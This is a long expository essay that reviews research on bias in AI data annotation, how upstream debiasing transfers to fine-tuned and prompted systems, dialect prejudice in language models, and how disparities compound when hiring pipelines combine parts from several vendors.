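Increasingly, a language model proposes the labels and people check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this arrangement with 410 crowd workers, most of whom labelled excerpts from New Yorkers' conversations about Covid-19 and vaccination. The workers could choose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for an outside influence on someone's decision, and five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, as text with a note that it came from AI, or as choices already highlighted on the screen.

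A majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels without seeing its suggestions. The share rose to between 81% and 87% when workers saw them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. Workers who saw the suggestions felt more confident about their answers but spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group. Part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

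The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the speakers. Unaided workers marked "basing decisions on data" as a motive in 4 of the 200 excerpts, and workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text marked it in 19. A health department that relied on the second set of labels would think evidence mattered much more to these New Yorkers.

Assisted labels also made the model look better than it was. Schroeder and colleagues compared the same GPT-4 labels with two sets of human labels, using the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions.

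Some of the workers who followed GPT-4's suggestions may have been right to. The task was difficult, unaided workers often disagreed with each other, and there was no independent answer key. Some researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues found that AI annotators made fewer errors than people, although the AI errors were often harder to explain. Current models would probably make better suggestions than GPT-4, but that could also give people less reason to check them.

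The experiment did not involve dialect or toxicity, so applying its result to the greeting is an inference. If a model trained on older labels suggests "toxic" for such a post, a dialect speaker may well accept the suggestion, even if they would have disagreed without it. The old bias would then enter a new dataset as a human-approved label. A developer can reduce this risk by having people label a sample before they see any suggestions, and testing the model only on that sample.

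### Why annotators seldom correct a biased guideline

Annotators have little power to change a guideline that treats a group unfairly, though they might be expected to notice the problem because they see the examples one by one. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports fieldwork at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that labelled images for clients. A reviewer in Buenos Aires said that when she couldn't answer a question, she asked the team leader, who asked a quality analyst, who asked the client's contact person. The client had the final say. On one project she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along.

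The Sofia company once labelled faces for a phone's recognition software. The client's instructions listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no category for Middle Eastern people, although about 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East. The annotator who managed the project did not remember his colleagues asking any questions, and the labels seemed obvious to him. The company's founder said that when in doubt, "we usually obey everything that they say".

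Several things discouraged objections. Most annotators did not know what the client would do with the labels, so they could hardly foresee whom a bad category might harm. Deadlines were often so short that annotators struggled to meet them. The founder doubted that clients would spend time or money on bias, and an intern thought clients preferred a contractor that "doesn't ask too many questions". The chain of questions was meant for finding out what the client wanted, and was a poor way to tell the client that its categories were wrong.

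Many of the annotators did not feel imposed on. They found clear instructions and short lists of categories helpful. When one client left the categories open, the team in Buenos Aires spent its time guessing what the client would like. Annotators given more freedom would therefore also need time to use it and some knowledge of the purpose of the work.

The fieldwork dates from 2019 and concerns images rather than text, as does much research on annotators' work, which limits what it can show about language AI. Most of the 25 Indian annotators interviewed for *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) also labelled images or video, mainly for the car industry. A newer study of computer vision, *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025), found that workers' backgrounds influenced their decisions, and that social biases could result when the client's instructions did not account for this. The same hierarchy probably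 exists in text annotation, since it comes from the relationship between client and contractor. It is less clear whether annotators notice more problems in text.

Measurement adds to the pressure, because time spent questioning a category does not show up in a count of finished items. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studied two outsourcing centres in India, with fieldwork that included 160 hours of observation in 2022. It found that counting was part of everyday annotation work, and it found a general presumption that everything about the work could be counted.

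Agreement scores can penalise the annotators who know most. In the invented example, suppose the contractor compares each annotator's answer about the greeting with the majority answer of five people who don't speak the dialect. A dialect speaker will disagree with that majority 65% of the time, and another non-speaker 46% of the time. If the contractor drops annotators with low agreement, it will drop dialect speakers first. The next panel will agree more often, but fewer of its members will know the dialect.

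Clients could recruit a more varied group, but they rarely do. Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023), in *A hunt for the Snark*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and surveyed another 44. They had thoughtful ideas about diversity among annotators, but seldom planned for it when they commissioned a dataset. The practitioners blamed practical obstacles, including their limited view of the hiring process. According to Munir and colleagues, many teams also regard subjective judgement as a source of unwanted bias and fear that varied annotators would make results harder to reproduce.

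The practitioners' point about hiring shows how using a contractor affects responsibility. The client can't see whom the contractor has hired, and the contractor has no reason to look for dialect speakers unless the client requests them. But clients can specify whom they want in the order, as Goyal and colleagues did with three groups. Not being able to see the annotators is therefore a weak excuse for a client that never asked about them.

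### Pay and conditions

Low or uncertain pay makes it riskier for annotators to disagree. The Buenos Aires company paid its annotators $1.70 an hour in 2019, which was Argentina's minimum wage and left them well below the poverty line, but they had salaries and benefits. The Sofia company paid its freelancers per picture or label, and many wanted steadier work.

Recent research is more informative about how payment affects labels than about current wages. Munir and colleagues found that annotators in poorer countries suppress their own judgement and guess what the client wants, because they fear they won't be paid otherwise. This fear is realistic, since Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as a sign of bad work and rejected large numbers of annotators, who then received nothing. Widespread disagreement more often means that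 the instructions are unclear or the text lacks necessary context, so rejecting annotators punishes them for the client's mistake without correcting it.

Other people are excluded because they lack the equipment, whatever the work pays. About 60% of potential annotators in emerging economies have only a smartphone, according to Munir and colleagues, and most annotation tools require a computer. Some women in South Asia annotate in secret because their families disapprove. The same review mentions experiments with monitoring annotators' faces and even their brainwaves.

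Outsiders cannot easily check what annotators earn. Kunilovskaya and colleagues list pay among the details that papers often omit. Even a client that cares about annotators' pay may have to trust the contractor. For example, the contractor assured Goyal and colleagues that annotators received at least the local minimum wage.

### One standard or several?

Some researchers want datasets to keep every annotator's answer, not just the majority's. In the greeting example, a single label would hide that 90% of dialect speakers but only 40% of other people find the post harmless. With all the answers, a company that runs a forum for dialect speakers could use those speakers' judgement. Developers could also report how well a model matches each group's answers, because a single accuracy figure mostly reflects the larger group.

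However, a moderator has to either remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Three of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought that some of their material was truly ambiguous but still needed one label per item. Keeping every answer also means keeping bad ones, since the annotators with racist beliefs disagreed with their colleagues too. A dataset that treats all disagreement as valuable gives their ratings the same standing as a dialect speaker's. Recording who gave which answer also requires personal information that annotators may not want to share.

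Harvey and colleagues separate the causes of disagreement between annotators. If an annotator ignored the instructions, the client should correct the error or retrain the annotator. If the instructions are unclear, the client needs to rewrite them, and if the post doesn't contain enough information, the client needs to provide more context. Only some disagreement comes from differences in values or experience, and this is the kind that a majority vote wrongly discards.

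Asking the same person again some weeks later can help separate guesses from settled opinions, because people who were guessing are more likely to change their answer. Researchers almost never do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found only 56 papers reporting such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of NLP research.

For subjective questions, it is probably better to store the individual answers and still apply one published rule when a decision is needed. The rule might be that a majority of dialect speakers decides about posts in their dialect. This costs more because the client needs enough speakers on each panel, and the speakers will sometimes disagree, as the three who read the C4 documents did. But the client has to state whose judgement counts, so annotators and users can object to the choice.

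Organisations can also let annotators discuss hard cases. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement over hate speech in conflict zones can reach 71%, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve it. Discussion is slower than voting, and a senior or confident member can dominate it. But it lets annotators explain that a guideline is wrong, which is useful if the client is willing to change it.

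## How much bias a model developer can remove

Many organisations now adapt the same general model, made by one large company, for their own purposes. If reducing bias in that model also makes the systems built on it fairer, it makes sense to place most of the duty on a few developers, because one correction would reach every deployer. Otherwise, an employer that buys a carefully debiased model could still end up with a CV screener that rejects good candidates from some groups.

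How much bias a developer can remove seems to depend on how the employer adapts the model. In fine-tuning, the employer or its vendor changes the model itself by continuing the training on its own examples, such as ten years of labelled CVs. In prompting, the employer only writes instructions ("Rate this applicant from 1 to 10") and perhaps adds a few worked examples. Nearly all the early experiments studied fine-tuning, but many deployers now do no training.

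### What bias transfer means

Researchers call a bias they measure in the general model "intrinsic" and a gap between groups in the finished system "extrinsic". An intrinsic test might check how much more probable the model makes "he is a surgeon" than "she is a surgeon". An extrinsic test checks how often the finished system gets male and female surgeons right. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, measured the extrinsic gap for each occupation y as a ratio of true positive rates:

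TPR ratio = P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, "she") / P(Ŷ = y | Y = y, "he")

Here Y is a person's real occupation, Ŷ is the system's prediction, and "she" or "he" is the pronoun in the person's biography. A ratio of 1 means the system correctly predicts the occupation equally often for both groups, which is the part of equalised odds that concerns suitable applicants.

Bias transfer is the relation between the intrinsic measure and the extrinsic gap. Some studies look for a correlation, checking whether the occupations with the strongest stereotypes in the general model also have the largest gaps in the finished system. Others change the general model and see whether the gaps change too. Only the second kind of study can show a developer whether its work will help anyone, because a correlation can also arise when the web pages and the employer's CVs come from the same society and contain the same stereotypes.

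### Early tests with fine-tuning

Around 2020, about a third of papers on bias in NLP were about word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words and were a standard component of language systems. Researchers assumed that less biased embeddings would make applications fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested this by making some embeddings less stereotyped and others more so, and building hundreds of systems on them. Some detected hate speech in English or Spanish, and others did coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to.

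No relationship between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application held across tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate correlation in coreference resolution, where the intrinsic measure and the task used the same career words, but it appeared with only one of the two embedding algorithms. In English hate speech detection, one way of altering the embeddings gave a positive correlation and the other a negative one. The existing intrinsic test for Spanish, a literal translation from English, partly measured grammatical gender because almost all its nouns for both science and art were feminine. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues concluded that developers should test the application directly.

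Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) report a more hopeful result in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Hate speech detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they associate the names of some groups with abuse. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on such names. They then removed its final layer, which produces the answer, and fine-tuned the rest on new posts without the penalty. This imitates a deployer who starts from a developer's debiased model and does nothing further to reduce bias.

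The posts came from Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers tested the detectors on 25,000 harmless sentences from the New York Times that mention these groups. The table shows how many of these sentences each detector flagged.

| Upstream data → fine-tuning data | No mitigation | Mitigation upstream only | Mitigation during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
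| Gab → other Gab posts | 31% | 19% | 16% |
| Stormfront → Gab | 28% | 25% | 19% |
| Gab → Stormfront | 27% | 19% | 16% |

Upstream mitigation removed between a third and four fifths as much bias as mitigation during fine-tuning. The results varied a lot between training runs, especially without mitigation, but the three methods ranked in the same order in a larger test on artificial sentences. Upstream mitigation did not make the detectors worse at finding hate speech, whereas mitigation during fine-tuning did in the Gab experiments that started from Stormfront, where the F1 score fell from about 50 to 43 out of 100.

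Mitigation did not always help. In coreference resolution, the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points without mitigation and 9.3 points with it. On tweets in African American English, upstream mitigation cut the false alarm rate from 21% to 19%, while mitigation during fine-tuning raised it slightly.

In the successful tests, the upstream developer already knew that the deployer wanted to detect hateful or toxic posts. The developer of a general model doesn't know this, and Steed and colleagues studied a case closer to this situation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict 28 occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies without pronouns. Before fine-tuning, they altered the general model in several ways. They used an algorithm to subtract the gender-related part of each word's representation, added random noise, and in one version skipped pretraining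 altogether.

None of this changed the gaps much. However strongly they applied the algorithm, the model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon's occupation if the biography had used "he" rather than "she". The model without pretraining was less accurate (80% instead of 86%), but its gaps followed almost the same pattern across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. A weak algorithm can't explain this result. The model had learned no stereotypes from the web, so the biographies alone were enough to produce the bias.

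Steed and colleagues then estimated how much each source of bias contributed:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (intrinsic bias) + β₂ × (share of "she" biographies) + controls

When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher. A change in intrinsic bias as large as the one the algorithm produced for nurses was associated with a difference of only 0.5% in the ratio. Without these controls, intrinsic bias and the final gaps correlated (0.43), mostly because both reflected which jobs men and women do.

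Pretraining mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned certain groups, including gay people, from the fine-tuning data. This removed the usual pattern of bias from a model without pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people on the web often use it as an insult. So a deployer that cleans its own data can still end up with bias from the developer's pretrained model.

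Cleaning the data is also difficult. When Steed and colleagues gave each occupation equal numbers of "he" and "she" biographies, the gaps hardly moved. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with a similar model, BERT, and found the same. They then searched for other words that hint at gender and deleted the 75 most common, which reduced the gap for every occupation in the pretrained model. Only someone who holds the fine-tuning data can make this correction. For a screener fine-tuned on old CVs, that is the employer or its vendor.

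### When the deployer only writes a prompt

An employer that only writes a prompt has no fine-tuning data to correct. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, studied this case with four models that anyone can download: two sizes of Llama 3, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they took how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and subtracted how often it chose it when the pronoun was female. They did this first with the model's plain next-word predictions, and then with a multiple-choice prompt.

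The biases before and after prompting had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. In a question-answering test, the correlations for some other characteristics were weaker, such as 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality, but the correlation for age was 0.98.

These correlations show whether the pattern of bias stays the same, not whether its size does. Suppose a model's bias is 40 points towards men for carpenters, 20 towards men for drivers and 30 towards women for nurses. If a prompt halves all three, the correlation between the biases before and after is 1, although the model is half as biased. Something similar happened with Llama 3 70B, whose average bias fell from 22% to 10% with a plain prompt.

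The smaller Llama 3 8B improved less, from 37% to 28%, and only on sentences whose grammar settles the answer. On ambiguous sentences its bias rose slightly, from 46% to 49%. This is the more worrying result for hiring, since a CV rarely settles whether someone is suitable. (The paper gives exactly the same prompted results for Mistral 7B as for Llama 3 8B, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the Mistral figures need caution.)

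Developers usually train a general model further to follow instructions before they release it. In the two models for which Sivakumar and colleagues could compare versions with and without this training, it reduced stereotyping modestly at best. Average bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon, and the pattern across occupations stayed almost identical.

They also tried prompts meant to reduce bias. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid bias helped a little, and asking it to reconsider its answers made the bias slightly worse. Asking the question first with neutral placeholders in place of the occupations, and then with the real words, worked much better. This cut the average bias from 28% to 6% and the correlation to 0.69, but in the other three models the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above. Opening the prompt with false statements that reversed the stereotypes, such as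 that all drummers are women, reversed the pattern of bias in three models but not in Falcon, and an employer could hardly put such statements in a hiring prompt.

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning may respond better to such prompts. Testing four models isn't enough to establish this, and the most capable of them, Llama 3 70B, responded less to the placeholder method than the smaller model in the same family. All four are also well behind current commercial models. Still, the experiment shows why an employer can't assume that a well-written prompt will solve the problem. In a further test, the researchers partly reduced the bias by adjusting a few especially biased components inside the model, but a customer who rents a model over the internet can't do that.

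### What happens when a developer removes a stereotype

The prompting study did not show that a less biased general model would have made fairer decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, came closer to testing this. They asked three instruction-tuned models questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

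Gap = |P("women") − P("men")|

A gap of 0 means that the model gives both answers equally often, and a gap of 1 means that it always gives the same one. The researchers then retrained each model to make the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely, with a penalty for any difference between their probabilities. This penalty was essential because, without it, Gemma-2 moved from one extreme to the other and gave the counter-stereotypical answer with a probability of 1.000. A second penalty discouraged changes in the models' answers to neutral questions.

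Next, they fine-tuned the original and corrected models to make predictions about real people from census-style records, and measured how far each model departed from equalised odds between men and women. The table shows the gaps before and after the correction.

| Model | Gap in the general model | Equalised-odds gap: predicting income | Equalised-odds gap: predicting employment |
|---|---|---|---|
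| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.275 → 0.265 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.258 → 0.244 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.318 → 0.288 |

The correction removed 85 to 93% of the bias in the general models, but only 4 to 11% of the gap in the finished systems. Across three datasets, three models and three measures of fairness, fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons of fine-tuned systems and got worse in the other four. The two worst declines came when Llama predicted credit risk. The equalised-odds gap rose from 0.130 to 0.240, and the difference in approval rates more than doubled. The credit dataset is small, so chance may have played a part.

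The effect was probably small because most of the bias was in the records, not in the general model, so the model's developer couldn't remove it. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on the same records, with no language model involved. Its equalised-odds gap was 0.365 for income, within the range of the language models, and 0.612 for employment, about twice theirs.

Correcting both the language model and the training data sometimes reduced bias far more than correcting either alone. In a second arrangement, the language model was not fine-tuned for the task and only turned each record into numbers for a simple classifier. With Llama, the equalised-odds gap for employment was 0.268 without corrections, 0.258 after correcting the language model, and 0.262 after adding a copy of each training record with the gender reversed. Both corrections together reduced it to 0.167,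 and the other two models showed the same pattern. But the combination did little for fine-tuned systems. Prompting the corrected Phi-3 to reconsider its answers raised its employment gap from 0.288 to 0.443.

Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that developers and deployers should share the work, and their results support this for systems trained on the deployer's own data. They did not test a corrected model used with prompts alone. The developer's influence is probably greatest in that case, because the model is not trained on the deployer's records and so cannot learn a different bias from them.

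### Dialect prejudice after preference training

All these experiments measure stereotypes that a tester can name, such as those about women or gay people. Prejudice against a dialect is harder to detect because the text need not mention any group. Linguists have studied such prejudice in people since 1960 with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects or languages and say what they think of the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) adapted the technique to language models. They showed a model a tweet in African American English or its equivalent in standard American English, and had it describe the author without any mention of race in the prompt.

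*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research in which models gave comparatively positive descriptions when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested the author's race. The difference was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on annotators' preferences. Annotators can easily reject an answer that insults Black people, but they are less likely to notice that the model rates one applicant's email as less intelligent than another's with the same content.

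*Aligning to What?* (2025), however, used the same technique and found that every model it tested described African Americans unfavourably even when the prompt mentioned race. Preference training therefore doesn't reliably remove even the open form of the prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the two versions of a tweet separately and then together, and found more bias when they saw both. This matters in hiring because an employer might well ask a model to rank several applicants in one prompt. A developer who tests one text at a time could miss most of the bias, and the employer could reduce it by having the model assess each applicant separately.

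Several of these studies use the same collection of tweets, so they are less independent than they look. The tweets may differ from their standard versions in formality as well as dialect, and most applicants don't write to an employer as they write on Twitter. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) extends the method to housing decisions and to two Nigerian varieties of English. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and although two native speakers checked them, they may still not match how Nigerians write.

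Preference training may add to the prejudice. Developers usually train a reward model on annotators' choices, then use it to score the chatbot's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models generally gave higher scores to replies in white mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American English. Some speakers may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect, so this preference isn't necessarily wrong. Reward models were also less accurate on texts in the dialect, by 4% on average according to *Dialect vs Demographics*, which is harder to excuse. Only the developer can retrain the reward model or choose different annotators for it.

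### Direct and indirect duties

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that the fairness duties of a general model's developer are more indirect than direct, provided it doesn't also deploy the model. In their view, fairness depends on who uses the model, for what, and what people do with the output, so it isn't a property of the model itself. A developer can't know all this in advance, and because the evidence on bias transfer is conflicting, it can't be sure that its corrections will help anyone.

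They add that removing bias can make a model less useful. Many old American property deeds contain clauses, now illegal, that barred people of certain races from living in a house, and researchers have used language models to find them. A model "debiased" by its developer by keeping it away from racist language might no longer be able to do this.

Raman and colleagues still expect developers to fix egregious problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They also want developers to study how their decisions affect fairness later on and to disclose which organisations use their models and for what. A developer that can't afford the research should reveal enough for outsiders to do it. Deployers, who are closer to the people affected, should find out which groups use their systems, explain how the systems personalise their answers, and test for unfair results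 before and after release.

The first argument for placing more direct duties on developers is their greater access to the model. An employer that rents a model can't inspect its training text, retrain it or examine its reward model. The employer can change the prompt, but Sivakumar and colleagues found no debiasing prompt that worked for every model, and concluded that fairer pretrained models were the most direct solution. A small employer may also have too few applicants to detect a disparity. If 12 people from one group apply in a year, the shortlisting rate for that group will vary widely by chance. A developer can test for disparities by running thousands of paired CVs through its model in an afternoon.

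Raman and colleagues themselves warn that when many organisations use the same model, its biases can follow a person from one application to the next. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try elsewhere, but this helps less if every employer's screener runs on the same model, and no single employer can see this happening.

Their proposal also leaves it hard for outsiders to study how a developer's decisions affect fairness. It doesn't require developers to disclose training data or fine-tuning methods, because companies often treat these as trade secrets and researchers don't yet know how to interpret them. Developers can study the question themselves, but they have little reason to publish unflattering findings. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that developers keep much of the control and resources, and say that developers should meet strong standards of transparency and harm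 reduction.

Their reading of the evidence seems right for fine-tuning. A company that trains a screener on its own CVs controls the data that explain most of the gap, and it would be unfair to hold the general model's developer responsible for the judgements of the company's past managers. Their reading is less convincing for prompting, where the employer controls the wording, the cut-off and whether the model ranks applicants together, but the associations between a dialect and a person's character come from the developer's model.

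A developer can work to reduce bias without knowing every future use of its model. It knows that employers use general models to assess applicants, so it can test whether its model treats dialects and genders differently in that task, and try to reduce any differences it finds. The property deeds problem is a reason to make narrow corrections, which seem possible. When Arzaghi and colleagues removed most of the gender gap from their three models, the models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

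The results on income and employment show that the employer would still have to test its own system. To do that, it needs to know which model its vendor uses and whether the vendor has modified it. The developer also needs to know that someone is using the model to screen CVs. Raman and colleagues want these relationships disclosed partly because the developer and deployer can otherwise blame each other when an applicant complains.

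## How bias arises when parts from several suppliers are combined in deployment

Employers often screen CVs with software built from parts supplied by several companies. One vendor may supply a parser, which turns each CV into fields such as "degree" and "years of experience". Another may supply a ranker, which scores those fields against the job's requirements. The ranker's vendor may in turn rent the language model inside it from a developer the employer has never dealt with. Each supplier can test its own part, but the employer makes further choices when it uses the parts, and those choices can create disparities that no supplier's test would show.

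### What the employer controls

Besides the prompts and the cut-off, the employer controls which products it buys, which jobs it uses them for, who reviews the results and whether anyone monitors them.

Harmless-looking text in a prompt can change which candidates a language model selects for interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models about 110 real CVs from the IT sector and varied the candidates' apparent race and gender. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B's interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 2 percentage points. When the researchers added Meta's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed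 gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed these gaps, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the bias back.

Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, so an employer could hardly have predicted the effect by reading its own prompt. The size of the gap in real use is uncertain, because newer models may behave differently and the prompts typically lacked the detailed job description a real employer would include. But a supplier that tested its model with a generic prompt would have missed the gap.

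The form of answer requested from a model also affects its judgements. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, argue that readiness for use is a property of the whole configured system, not of the model alone. They tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs and asked for the judgement in six ways, including a yes-or-no decision, a score and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. When a model compared two CVs, its choice depended significantly on which came first. An employer whose software lists candidates alphabetically could therefore favour some ethnic groups, because the first letters of surnames tend to differ between groups.

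The cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in outcomes. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. The ratio between the groups' pass rates then depends on how selective the employer is:

| Group A passing | Group B passing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
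| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

A vendor that tested its ranker with the first cut-off could truthfully report that the ranker met the four-fifths rule. If an employer received ten times as many applications as usual but interviewed the same number of people, it would have to raise the cut-off and might then break the rule with the same software.

Human review protects against bias less than it appears to. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked alone, but picked the candidates favoured by a racially biased AI up to 90% of the time when they saw its recommendations. Even a careful recruiter can't reconsider applicants the software has rejected if they read only the CVs above its cut-off.

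### Two stages that pass and a system that fails

Disparities can also build up between stages. In this invented example, an employer uses a parser and then a ranker:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser passes | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Ranker passes, out of those remaining | 50% | 42.5% | 0.85 |
| Both pass | 45% | 34.4% | 0.765 |

Each product meets the four-fifths rule, and both vendors can say so honestly. The employer's system fails it, because the ratios multiply:

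overall ratio = 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765

The more stages a system has, the closer each one must come to equal treatment. For the whole system to reach 0.8, two stages with equal ratios need at least 0.894 each, three need 0.928 and five need 0.956. A vendor that aims for 0.8 in its own product is therefore aiming too low if an employer adds another stage with a similar disparity.

*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) derives the same multiplication for the chances of *qualified* applicants, but it assumes that the first stage treats groups fairly among people who are qualified for the job. This assumption often fails. The first stage may judge only whether applicants' CVs are good, and someone can have the skills for a job but a poor CV because nobody showed them how to write one.

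For example, suppose each group has 100 qualified applicants, but 90 in group A and only 70 in group B have CVs in a format the parser can read. The parser applies the same rule to both groups, passing every readable CV and rejecting the rest. If the ranker then passes half of the remaining qualified applicants in each group, the employer shortlists 45 from group A and 35 from group B. Neither vendor's test would find an error, because the parser's vendor measured how well it handles readable CVs and the ranker's vendor never saw the applicants the parser rejected.

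A later stage can sometimes compensate for bias in an earlier one. In the first example, the system would reach a ratio of 0.8 if the ranker passed 44.4% of group B's remaining applicants instead of 42.5%. But the ranker's vendor has no obvious reason to make this change, as its product already meets the rule. The change would also help different people from those the parser wrongly rejected. Bower and colleagues point out that if only one or two people from a minority group get interviews, even hiring all of them may not produce a fair result.

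### Fairness under composition

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved more general results about combining fair parts. They work mainly with individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are the probabilities that applicants u and v pass, and D(u, v) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much they differ in suitability. Suppose D is 0.1, and each of two stages passes u with certainty and v with a probability of 0.9. The gap at each stage is 0.1, the most the condition allows. But the chance of passing both stages is 1 for u and 0.81 for v, a gap of 0.19, which violates the condition.

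Other combinations have the same weakness. An applicant mainly needs one job, so a sensible measure is the chance that at least one employer shortlists them. Suppose each employer shortlists applicant u with probability 0.2 and applicant v with probability 0.1. After five independent applications, u has a 67% chance of being shortlisted at least once and v has a 41% chance. The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 26, although every employer was fair by this definition. If both keep applying, the gap eventually shrinks because both chances approach 100%. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any non-trivial measure of similarity, there are sets of individually fair decisions that become unfair when combined in this way.

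They conclude that testing components separately can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair. A parser with a ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, but a ranker with a ratio of 1.10 would bring the system up to 0.825. The system would then satisfy the rule for the group, but the people whom the parser misread would not benefit.

Sometimes the other component has nothing to do with hiring. Dwork and Ilvento discuss online job adverts, which compete for space with adverts for household goods. If sellers of household goods bid high to reach new mothers, those women will see fewer job adverts. The job advertiser may notice that it is reaching too few women and raise its bids for them. It then reaches more women without children, so its figures for men and women look equal, but mothers still don't see the advert. The advertiser may not have data on who is a parent, so it can't easily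 detect the problem.

The worst cases arise when a later stage compares people with whoever else is left. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Even if similar candidates are equally likely to be hired and every promotion goes to the best person, few minority employees will be promoted if managers usually place them with a more qualified colleague from the majority. Dwork and colleagues show that there is no upper limit on how unfair such a system can be, even with only two stages. A ranker that picks the best CV from each batch could produce the same unfairness if one group's applications tended to land in batches with stronger competition.

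### The accountability horizon

In the parser and ranker example, neither vendor could calculate the overall ratio from its own records. Cobbe and colleagues argue that this is now normal. They use the term "algorithmic supply chain" for a group of organisations that each control a component, pass data to one another, and together produce a result that none of them may have planned. A copywriting program that repackages OpenAI's GPT-3 is a short example of such a chain.

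An organisation usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those companies deal with. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which it can't see. An employer may know who sold it the ranker and whose language model the ranker uses, but not who labelled that model's data or what instructions the annotators had.

Suppliers also have a limited view of the chain, because a model developer may not know what its customers' customers do. To assess the risk of discrimination properly, someone would need to know both how the model was made and how the employer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues think that in many cases nobody has enough knowledge or control of both. The chain can also change from one use to the next, because the result of one step may determine which company's service handles the data next.

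Suggested ways to see further along the supply chain include requiring providers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do, or tracking data as it moves between companies. Customer checks would reveal only one or two more steps in the chain. Unequal power makes the problem worse, since a large provider can do without any single employer, but the employer may depend on the provider and have to accept its standard contract.

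The paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how much companies can find out in practice. Some employers probably know less than they could because they haven't asked their vendors questions such as which model their ranker uses.

### Four problems after a recruiter notices something

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) applies this analysis to hiring. It uses a fictional case to illustrate four problems, which it calls "convolutions".

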